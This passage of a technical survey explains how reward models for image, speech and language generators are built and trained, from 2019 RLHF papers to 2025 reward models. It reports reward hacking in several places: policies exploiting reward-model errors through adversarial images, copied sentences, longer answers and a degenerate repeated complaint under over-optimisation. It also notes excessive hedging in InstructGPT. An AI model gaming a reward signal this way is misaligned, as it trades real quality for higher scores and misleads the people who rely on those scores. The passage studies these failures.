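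The difference is much larger for real images. A colour image of 512×512 pixels has 786,432 values, and the reward's gradient contains a slope for each of them. A policy gradient uses only one reward number for the whole image, so estimating which changes help takes many samples. The survey reports that DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning when the reward was CLIP's score or an aesthetic score.

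Calculating the policy gradient requires the probability of each output. Xu and colleagues did not copy the method used for language models because a diffusion model does not provide this probability for a finished image. Other researchers have since treated each denoising step as a separate action, whose probability is easy to calculate.

Training a generator on the reward model's own gradient, unlike training it with a policy gradient, requires a differentiable reward model, which rules out some of the most accurate ones. UTMOS's full ensemble, for example, includes random forests, whose predictions stay constant under small changes to the input and then jump. A developer training a speech generator this way could instead use one of the ensemble's neural networks, or train a differentiable network to imitate the original reward, as LaSRO does for image generators that need only one or two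 steps.

### Why text blocks the direct route

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose it gives "good" a probability of 0.60 and "great" 0.40, and picks "good". A tiny change to the weights may move the first probability to 0.601, but the chosen token is still "good", so the reward model's score stays the same. With the random draw held fixed, the text changes only when a probability crosses the point at which a different token is picked. The derivative of the text with respect to the weights, ∂text/∂θ, is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the text jumps from one token to another, so the chain rule gives no useful gradient for training the weights.

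The reward model's gradient with respect to the word vectors doesn't solve this, because moving the vector for "good" slightly towards a higher score gives a vector that matches no word. Developers can feed the reward model a weighted average of word vectors, which can change smoothly, but the model was trained only on real words, so its scores for such mixtures may be unreliable.

Policy gradients avoid the problem because they differentiate the chosen text's probability, which changes smoothly with the weights. Speech and image generators that produce discrete tokens have the same problem.

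### How gradient training exploits errors

The reward's gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, whether or not viewers would notice the change. Suppose each of the 786,432 values in an image has a slope of 0.01 or −0.01, and we change each value by 0.001. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects almost cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.009. If each change has the same sign as its slope, the score rises by about 7.9, although the image looks nearly the same.

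A generator uses the same weights to produce all its images, so it can't set each pixel independently. This limits but does not prevent adversarial examples, which are images made to mislead a network. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* includes some for which the prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse and the target class was a cat.

A reward model can also make errors that people notice. PickScore often gives high scores to attractive images, sometimes ranking them above images that follow the prompt more closely. A generator trained heavily on these scores could therefore learn to make attractive images that don't match the prompt.

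Xu and colleagues found that ReFL overfitted rapidly without restraints. They multiplied the reward loss by 0.001 and alternated it with the generator's original training loss on real images and captions, which penalises the generator if it gets worse at producing ordinary pictures. Methods that use only scores can also overfit. RAFT's win rate fell from 49.9% to 21.0%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting over repeated rounds.

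## The first language-model reward models, for summaries and chat

Böhm's team had only 2,500 ratings and kept BERT frozen. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic collected tens of thousands of human judgements and retrained entire language models on them.

### From predicting words to scoring answers

A language model such as GPT-2 ends in an output layer, the unembedding, which turns the last token's vector into one number for each token in the vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, vectors of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its output layer is therefore a matrix of about 64 million weights.

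Four steps turn such a network into a reward model:

1. Remove the output layer.
2. Replace it with a scalar head, a linear layer with a single output. For this GPT-2, the head has 1,280 weights and perhaps a constant.
3. Feed in the prompt followed by the answer, and apply the head to the last token's vector.
4. Train the head and the transformer layers together on human judgements.

The score is r(x, y) = w · h + b, where h is the last token's vector, w holds the head's weights and b is a constant.

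Software has to locate the last real token in each text because it fills out the shorter texts in a training batch with meaningless padding tokens. The code in Lambert's textbook counts the real tokens in each text and reads the vector at the last of them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put the padding at the start, so the final position always held a real token.

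The transformer layers start with the weights learned from predicting text, but the head starts with random weights. Stiennon and colleagues found that the head's initial weights and the order of the comparisons both affected the result, so they trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on a development set.

These networks are very large relative to their human data. Stiennon's larger reward model had about 100,000 parameters for each comparison, while Christiano's Atari network had about 12. To limit overfitting, both OpenAI teams trained for a single epoch, so the network saw each judgement once. Lambert calls this the most common practice.

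A head can also score the text at more than one point. In a process reward model, which developers use for mathematical reasoning, the head gives the probability that each step of a solution is correct. The loss is the cross-entropy summed over the steps, so a person's label for a faulty third step applies directly to that step, whereas a standard reward model gets only one label for the whole answer.

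### A choice among four samples

Ziegler and colleagues trained reward models for four tasks: continuing a book passage in a happy style, continuing one in a vividly descriptive style, summarising news articles, and summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit. Raters hired through the data company Scale AI saw four samples for each prompt and picked the best. Showing four samples spreads the time needed to read the prompt over more text.

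The loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

L = −log [e^r(chosen) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))]

The fraction, a softmax, is the predicted chance that a person picks the chosen sample. (The paper prints the formula without its minus sign.) With two samples, the softmax reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. With four, the ratio of any two samples' chances still depends only on the difference between their scores.

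The table works through an example. The last two columns give the slope of the loss for each score.

| Sample | Score | Predicted chance | Slope if the rater picks A | Slope if the rater picks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.52 | −0.48 | +0.52 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.23 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| C | 0 | 0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.09 | +0.09 | −0.91 |

The loss is 0.66 if the rater picks A and 2.36 if the rater picks D. Training raises the chosen sample's score and lowers the other three, with the highest-scored of those falling most. Picking A shows that the rater prefers A to B, C and D, but not how the rater would order those three.

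In an earlier version of the project, raters gave scores from 1 to 10. Good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy changed. Many scores also clustered at values such as 7 and 8, so a careless rater could pass quality checks by always giving a typical score.

### Keeping the policy close to the original model

The reward model learned from text that ordinary language models write, and its scores for other kinds of text are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

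R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives text y, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model. The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. For news summaries, β was 0.1. If the policy makes a summary 100 times as probable as it was under the original model, its reward falls by 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46 points, on a scale where the scores of the original model's samples have a standard deviation of 1. Without the penalty, a policy trained for positive sentiment wrote strings of cheerful words that did not form sentences.

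A programming error once flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

### Good results on style, copying in summaries

For the two style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough. Raters preferred the trained policy's text to the original model's for 88% of prompts in the happy style and 86% in the descriptive one. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

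Summaries needed more data, up to 60,000 choices for each dataset. The team also found that they had to keep collecting labels as the policy changed. They retrained the reward model 19 times during each run, each time starting from the original language model with a new random head. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

But the policy copied most of its sentences whole from the source, 71% of them for Reddit posts and 98% for news, and raters slightly preferred a summary that repeated the first three sentences of the text. Copying did help accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries.

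Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The agreement figures, which measure how often two people picked the same sample out of four, are consistent with this. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

| Pair of people | Happy style | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
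| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On summaries, raters agreed with one another more than with the researchers, and the researchers agreed with one another most. The two groups seem to have applied different standards. Even a reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would have rewarded copying. Ziegler and colleagues did not report how accurately their reward model predicted held-out choices, so its errors may have added to the problem.

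### Closer work with the raters

Stiennon and colleagues, who included most of the same researchers, blamed the earlier result on poor labels. The earlier project had retrained its reward model constantly, so a bad rater's choices could enter the model before anyone noticed. The new project collected comparisons in large batches and retrained between them. The first reward model was trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on all 64,832. Thousands of these were between summaries written by policies trained on earlier reward models.

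The researchers also trained the raters, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before comparing two summaries of a Reddit post, raters wrote what they understood from each summary without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. Raters then gave their preference on a nine-point confidence scale, but the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss used only which summary they preferred.

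On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. When researchers discussed the pairs, their agreement rose to about 95%, so not all of the disagreement came from fixed differences in taste.

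Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team collected just one label for most pairs so that it could cover more of them. Although comparisons that raters felt unsure about were less useful than others, leaving them out made the reward model less accurate.

### The effect of size and data

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8, so doubling the model size helped about as much as tripling the data. If these rates held across the whole range, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons would add 3.3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest would add about 11.

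These gains are small for the effort, since the training set had already taken thousands of hours to rate. Newer reward models start from much stronger language models, so the same rates may not apply to them.

### Accuracy when one system wrote both summaries

The team then measured how often its two main reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with individual raters. Within each row of the table, the same system wrote both summaries in every pair, so the reward models couldn't gain accuracy by recognising the better system, as the speech predictors could. ROUGE is the word-overlap measure that Böhm's team also tested. The last column shows the result of always picking the longer summary.

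| Writer of both summaries | Two raters | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model | ROUGE | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model trained on human summaries | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B model trained on human summaries | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B policy trained on the reward model | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B model trained on news summaries | 66.9% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

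The larger reward model agreed with a rater about as often as another rater did. The agreement rates between pairs of raters have standard errors of 1.7 to 5.9 points, which are too large to tell whether the model or the second rater agreed more often. On the summaries in the table's first row, a group of at least three raters agreed with an individual rater 74.4% of the time, more often than either the model or a single rater did.

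The third row matters most for reinforcement learning, because the reward model has to compare outputs of the policy it is training. Its accuracy fell to 62.3% in that row, and ROUGE did no better than chance. Raters also found these summaries hard to tell apart and agreed on only 60.4% of pairs.

The last row shows how well the reward models, trained only on Reddit data, transferred to news. The larger one agreed with the raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another. But always picking the longer summary would have matched the raters 62.4% of the time, so the reward model may owe some of its accuracy to a preference for length. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% as the smaller reward model's accuracy on news, but its detailed results give 64.8% and list 62.4% as the accuracy of choosing by length.) Böhm's reward model had failed on a larger change of task,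 from summaries of single articles to summaries of several articles at once.

### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues also built pairs of texts in which one was meant to be better. The table shows how often each reward model scored that text higher.

| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | The same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
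| The post's title | A random title from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| The post's title | The same title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human summary of an embarrassing story | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

Both reward models nearly always detected when a summary swapped who did what to whom, a change that a word-counting measure would hardly register because the words stay the same. Yet the larger model was only slightly better than chance at rejecting a title written twice, and the smaller one usually preferred a summary with an irrelevant request for advice at the end. About two-thirds of the posts came from relationship forums, where people often ask for advice, so the smaller model may have learned to reward the request itself.

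In another test, raters made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other raters compared the edited and original versions. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83.7% of the time, while the second group of raters preferred it 85.6% of the time. The model did about as well as people when the edit made the summary longer (89.2% against 88.6%) but much worse when the edit made it shorter (66.0% against 76.2%). A policy trained on these scores can gain reward by adding words, and the trained policies did write longer summaries than the human references.

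Raters nevertheless chose the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy over the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. A larger policy, also trained with a reward model, did better still. After a correction for length, raters preferred its summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

### Too much optimisation

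The team also trained policies against an earlier reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. The summaries improved at first, but as the policies moved further from the original model, the predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference fell. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human choices.

The most heavily optimised policy wrote nearly the same complaint about every post. Many of its summaries said that a landlord, an employee or the post's author "stubbornly" put something off, and they often ended with a misspelt plea for help. The gist of the post was still recognisable. Ibarz's frozen reward models for Atari games had failed in the same way.

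When the team generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the learned reward models to choose.

### Rankings of four to nine answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from summaries to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Most of their prompts came from users of OpenAI's models, who asked for stories, ideas, explanations and rewrites. They trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions and called it InstructGPT.

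About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts, which would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons if there were no ties.

At first, the team shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted within one epoch. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them, so the network updated its weights on the same answer eight times. The 36 comparisons also contain much less information than 36 separate judgements would, because if a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.

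The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element:

L = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

The sum over all pairs for a prompt is divided by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine answers has the same total weight as one with four. Suppose a contractor ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst and the network scores them all equally. Before the division, each of the six pairs contributes a slope of −0.5 for its winner and +0.5 for its loser. A wins three pairs, so its slope is 3 × (−0.5)/6 = −0.25. B wins two and loses one, which gives −0.08, and C and D have slopes of +0.08 and +0.25. One update therefore moves all four scores towards the contractor's order.

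Keeping the pairs together also saves computation, because the network scores each of the nine answers once and uses those scores for all 36 pairs. Shuffled pairs need 36 passes by Ouyang and colleagues' count, or 72 if both answers in a pair count separately. With the pairs kept together, the reward model no longer overfitted, and its validation accuracy improved considerably.

### A small reward model for a large policy

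The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, but its reward model had 6 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say they chose the smaller network because it needed much less computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable.

Instability mattered because Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model's weights to initialize the value function in PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. The value function is a network that estimates from an unfinished answer what score the finished answer will receive. A badly trained reward model would have been a poor starting point for it.

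Stiennon's results suggest that a larger reward model would have predicted the contractors' preferences better, if it had trained reliably. The smaller one was still good enough to improve a policy about 29 times its size. The contractors 85% of the time preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to answers from GPT-3, which is the same size.

### Accuracy on raters left out of training

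A reward model might learn the habits of the people who supplied its data. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn and using three random seeds. The models predicted the judgements of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the contractors left out with 69.6% accuracy.

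The reward models had therefore learned mostly preferences that the contractors shared. But the contractors in all five groups had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and asked the same researchers their questions. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. These results give little idea of how well the reward models would predict the preferences of people with other backgrounds or different instructions.

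The paper also describes a second set of "held-out" raters, whom the company hired separately, without the screening test, to judge the finished models. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the contractors who supplied the training data. The 69.6% accuracy is not comparable with the 77.3% agreement because the two figures concern different people.

Preferences that raters share can still lead to bad answers. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when a simple question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The contractors may have favoured hedging in general, and the reward model would then have learned to do the same.

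### The three OpenAI projects compared

| | Ziegler | Stiennon | Ouyang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Style and summaries | Reddit summaries | General requests |
| Parameters in the reward model | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 6 billion |
| Form of judgement | Best of four | Better of two | Ranking of four to nine |
| Amount of data | 5,000 choices per style, up to 60,000 per summary dataset | 64,832 comparisons | 33,000 prompts with 6 to 36 pairs each |
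| Accuracy on human choices | Not reported | 70–71% on summaries by imitation-trained models, 62% on the trained policy's own (6.7B) | 72.4% on contractors in the training data, 69.6% on others |
| Raters' agreement with one another | 38% on style, 46% on Reddit (chance is 25%) | 72% (chance is 50%) | 72.6% |

Ziegler's agreement figures look much lower partly because two people are less likely to pick the same sample out of four than out of two. Stiennon's and Ouyang's reward models have similar accuracies, but the tasks and test pairs differ, so the accuracies don't show which model was better. Both accuracies are close to the rate at which raters agree with each other, although that rate is not a strict upper limit.

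### Preference-model pretraining

Anthropic's researchers wanted to train reward models, which they called preference models, with less human data. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they added a stage called preference-model pretraining between ordinary language-model training and training on human feedback.

The extra stage uses large public collections that supply comparisons without hired raters. Two come from Reddit and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where readers vote on posts. A third comes from Wikipedia edits that other editors reversed as vandalism. In each pair, the article before the vandalism counts as better than the article after it.

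These comparisons are only loosely related to the quality of a chatbot's answer. A popular Reddit comment, for example, may be funny rather than helpful. But the network can learn from them how to rank texts, and then needs fewer comparisons from raters to learn their standard. The Anthropic team found that the extra stage helped the model make much better use of small datasets. It often raised the final accuracy too, so it could still help when human data was plentiful.

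According to *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), a later paper on reward models for different groups of users, the Anthropic researchers also found that a second term in the loss helped the network transfer to new data:

L = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) − μ log p(better | prompt)

Here p is the probability that the network, used as a language model, gives to the preferred text, and μ sets the weight of the second term. The first term trains the network to rank texts, and the second trains it to write the preferred one. The network must therefore keep its next-word output layer alongside the scalar head during this stage. One plausible reason this helps is that the second term preserves knowledge of language that training on ranking alone might erode.

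### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic used the same procedure for a chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked with a model that offered two responses at every turn. In one type of conversation they asked for help and chose the more helpful response, and in the other, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. To teach harmlessness, training must reverse the red-teaming choices so that the less harmful response counts as the preferred one.

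The researchers usually trained for a single epoch with a fixed learning rate. Because each comparison was new to the network, a single run showed how accuracy grew with the amount of data. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both the number of comparisons and the size of the network, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same pattern for summaries.

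The trends were somewhat more regular when a preference model learned only helpfulness or only harmlessness than when it learned from a mixture. The two standards can produce opposite rankings. If a user asks how to open a locked door without a key, detailed instructions would probably win a comparison for helpfulness, while a refusal might win one for harmlessness. A network with a single scalar head has to infer from the conversation which standard applies. Ouyang and colleagues had met the same conflict and settled it by instructing contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. The InstructGPT reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one used to evaluate its policy.

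## Language-model reward models in 2025 and 2026

Many reward models for chatbots still use the design that Ziegler's team used in 2019, a pretrained language model with a scalar head in place of its output layer. The Bradley-Terry loss is also still common. Recent gains have come mostly from stronger language models and better comparison data. Reward models are also needed less for some tasks, because software can check a mathematical answer directly or run a program's tests.

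### NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter reward model

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using a reward model with 72 billion, five to nine times as many. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT with a reward model smaller than the policy.

The team started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba, and trained it with a scalar head on 82,000 comparisons. About 46,000 of these came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of annotated answers. Training for one epoch gave the best results.

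The rest were synthetic. A language model rewrote each prompt to be slightly off-topic, and a strong model answered the rewritten version. That answer became the worse one in the pair, and a weaker model's answer to the original prompt became the better one. The reward model therefore couldn't rank these pairs correctly just by picking the stronger model's answer. The team also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work.

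To choose a size, the team trained reward models from four versions of Qwen2.5. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Parameters | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0 | 96.7 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 | 96.9 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 | 98.6 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 98.4 |

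A tenfold increase in size added only about three points, but it removed around 40% of the errors.

The choice of language model mattered as well as its size. Qwen3-14B can write out long reasoning before it answers. With this thinking mode off, it scored slightly lower as a reward model than the older Qwen2.5-14B (91.7 against 93.2). It scored 46.4 with the mode on, which is worse than guessing. The team suspected that the comparisons it used did not suit the thinking mode, and that Qwen3's training had focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

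### Effects of a small reward model on the policy

The Nemotron-Cascade team also used reward models of different sizes to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, in which a language model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts from real users. ArenaHard scores can include style control, a statistical correction that removes the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers.

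The largest reward model produced the policy with the highest style-controlled score. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored much higher without style control than with it, and had raised its reward during training by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with the largest reward model was around 3% more accurate on a mathematics contest than the one trained with the smallest, but their results on code differed by less than 1%.

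The small reward model gave noisier scores, and training tended to collapse. The team used three remedies. They added a KL penalty, they averaged the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, and they squeezed the rewards for each prompt into the range from −1 to 1:

shaped reward = tanh((r − mean) / standard deviation)

Suppose seven of eight answers to a prompt score 0 and one scores 8. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.65, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would normally turn the 8 into 2.65. The tanh function reduces this to 0.99, which limits the damage if the score is a mistake.

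| Remedies used with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty and averaging within answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

The last remedy allowed 400 more steps of training. The ordinary score rose but the style-controlled score fell slightly, so the policy had probably gained little beyond style. Training was stable without any of these remedies when it used the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy.

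Even with the large reward model, prompts unlike those in its training data often made the policy's training unstable, so the team reused prompts from the comparisons. They also left out mathematics, because including it in early experiments had lowered the policy's accuracy on the contest by 2%. In a later stage, software that checks the final answer supplied the reward for mathematics.

Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring reward model did not always produce the best policy. The team suggests that above a score of about 90, small gains on RewardBench matter less than whether a policy can exploit the reward model.

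### Training on 15 million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, varied both the size of the network and the amount of data in *WorldPM*, while NVIDIA's experiment varied only the size. They returned to Anthropic's idea of training on public votes before using human annotations. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, counted the answer with more net votes as the better one, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

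They chose Stack Exchange after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, a model trained on Stack Exchange reached 76.7%, compared with 66.1% for Quora and 59.5% for Reddit. A model trained only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board reached 75.0%, which means that much of what it learned from mathematical answers also applied to other subjects.

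The benefit of more data depended on the kind of test. The table shows how the Bradley-Terry loss on each kind changed during training.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting factual errors and off-topic or incomplete answers | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Picking the correct answer in code, mathematics, science and instruction following | No improvement on any of six tests | Slight improvement on two tests, worse on the hardest | Falls on all six |
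| Predicting the opinions of users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Soon levels off or rises | Soon levels off or rises | Soon levels off or rises |

The last row is the most troubling, since a reward model's main purpose is to predict opinions. The 72-billion-parameter model was hardly better than the 7-billion-parameter one on these tests.

The WorldPM team looked for an explanation in style. They fitted a formula to each test set that predicted the preferred answer from both the reward scores and four style features, namely length and the number of lists, headings and bold phrases:

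P(A preferred to B) = σ(α (r(A) − r(B)) + β · z)

Here z holds the differences in style between A and B, and α and β are the fitted weights. A test set that favours long answers gets a high weight on length, so the reward model no longer loses accuracy for being neutral about length. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's opinions, where it was still slightly behind. The correction made little difference on the judgements of the trained annotators, who had followed strict guidelines. Even with the correction, more training data brought no improvement on opinions, so style doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

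### Why small networks rely on length

WorldPM measured reliance on style with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose answer A is longer in 50 of 100 pairs, and a reward model picks the longer answer in 70 pairs, 35 where it is A and 35 where it is B. The phi coefficient between the model's choices and length is then 0.4. If people pick the longer answer in 60 pairs, also split equally between A and B, their coefficient is 0.2.

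In the Stack Exchange data, voters preferred longer answers, but the reward models' choices correlated more strongly with length than the voters' did. This difference shrank as the network and its training set grew.

Very early in training, the reward model was correct on 82% of pairs in which the better answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. This suggests that the model first learned to prefer longer answers, an easy rule that fits most pairs. To reduce the loss further, the network has to find features that also explain the exceptions, and larger networks seem to do this better.

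### When forum pretraining helps

A reward model pretrained on votes still needs training on direct human judgements. The WorldPM team compared 72-billion-parameter models with and without pretraining on forum votes. The table shows their percentage accuracy after further training on a small and a large set of comparisons.

| Test | Comparisons used | Without forum stage | With forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|
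| Chatbot users' choices | 7,000 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Chatbot users' choices | 800,000 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| Correct mathematical answers | 7,000 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| Correct mathematical answers | 800,000 | 79.4 | 83.0 |

The forum stage helped less when more comparisons were available, as Anthropic had also found. NVIDIA started from the published model when training on its own 82,000 comparisons. That model was ahead early in training, but ordinary Qwen2.5 caught up and finished with 95.2 on RewardBench, against 94.1 for the published model.

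Alibaba's researchers also trained the pretrained model further on preferences, then used its scores to train a language model with reinforcement learning. They report gains of 4% to 8% on their in-house evaluations, which outsiders can't check.

### Checking comparisons with people and software

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the networks small and concentrated on the data. They had noticed that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. They collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, most without original human labels, and used people and software to find the reliable ones.

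The first stage went through eight rounds and produced about a million comparisons. Each round worked as follows:

1. People check a small set of pairs. They must look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves.
2. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models, and the team tests it on the pairs that people have checked.
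3. Software finds unchecked pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes and uncertain predictions.
4. Several language models label these new pairs by vote, after seeing similar human-checked pairs as examples.

The number of new pairs in step 3 depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigned to the human's choice. If p is 0.5 or less, software retrieves eight similar pairs. If p is higher, meaning the model predicted the choice correctly, it retrieves 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up. For example, it retrieves four pairs when p = 0.6 and one when p = 0.9.

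The second stage used no new human labels. A pair stayed in if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its original label; otherwise, language models decided. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided another filter. About 26 million comparisons passed.

### What human checking contributed

In a test of an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the small starting set produced a reward model no better than one trained on the starting set alone. In contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated comparisons beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

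Liu and colleagues also tested parts of the procedure in its first round. Labels from language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and showing those models similar human-checked examples added another 0.9 points. The effect of human checking depended on how the annotators worked.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 | – |
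| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full instructions | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people annotated a different subset of pairs each time. Before annotation, reward models trained on these subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large to be. The annotators apparently produced far better training data when they could check facts and code than when they could only read the answers.

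When Liu and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in rejected comparisons and added these pairs to the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

### New small models against old large ones

The finished reward models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The table compares some of them with two 70-billion-parameter models from 2024, one of which comes from Wang and colleagues' work on HelpSteer2-Preference. The "misleading style" column covers pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the better one. All figures in the table are percentages.

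| Model | Parameters | RewardBench | Chatbot users' choices | Misleading style | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron | 70 billion | 93.9 | 64.2 | 47.8 | 71.6 |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 95.1 | 64.2 | 54.0 | 73.8 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 65.3 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 90.3 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 | 8 billion | 93.7 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
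| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.4 | 77.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

The smallest model predicted users' choices slightly better than either of the 70-billion-parameter models, which are more than a hundred times as large. On RewardBench, however, it scored nine to ten points lower than they did.

However, the small model scored only 34.0 on questions with several equally correct answers in the newer RewardBench 2, compared with 86.2 for INF-ORM.

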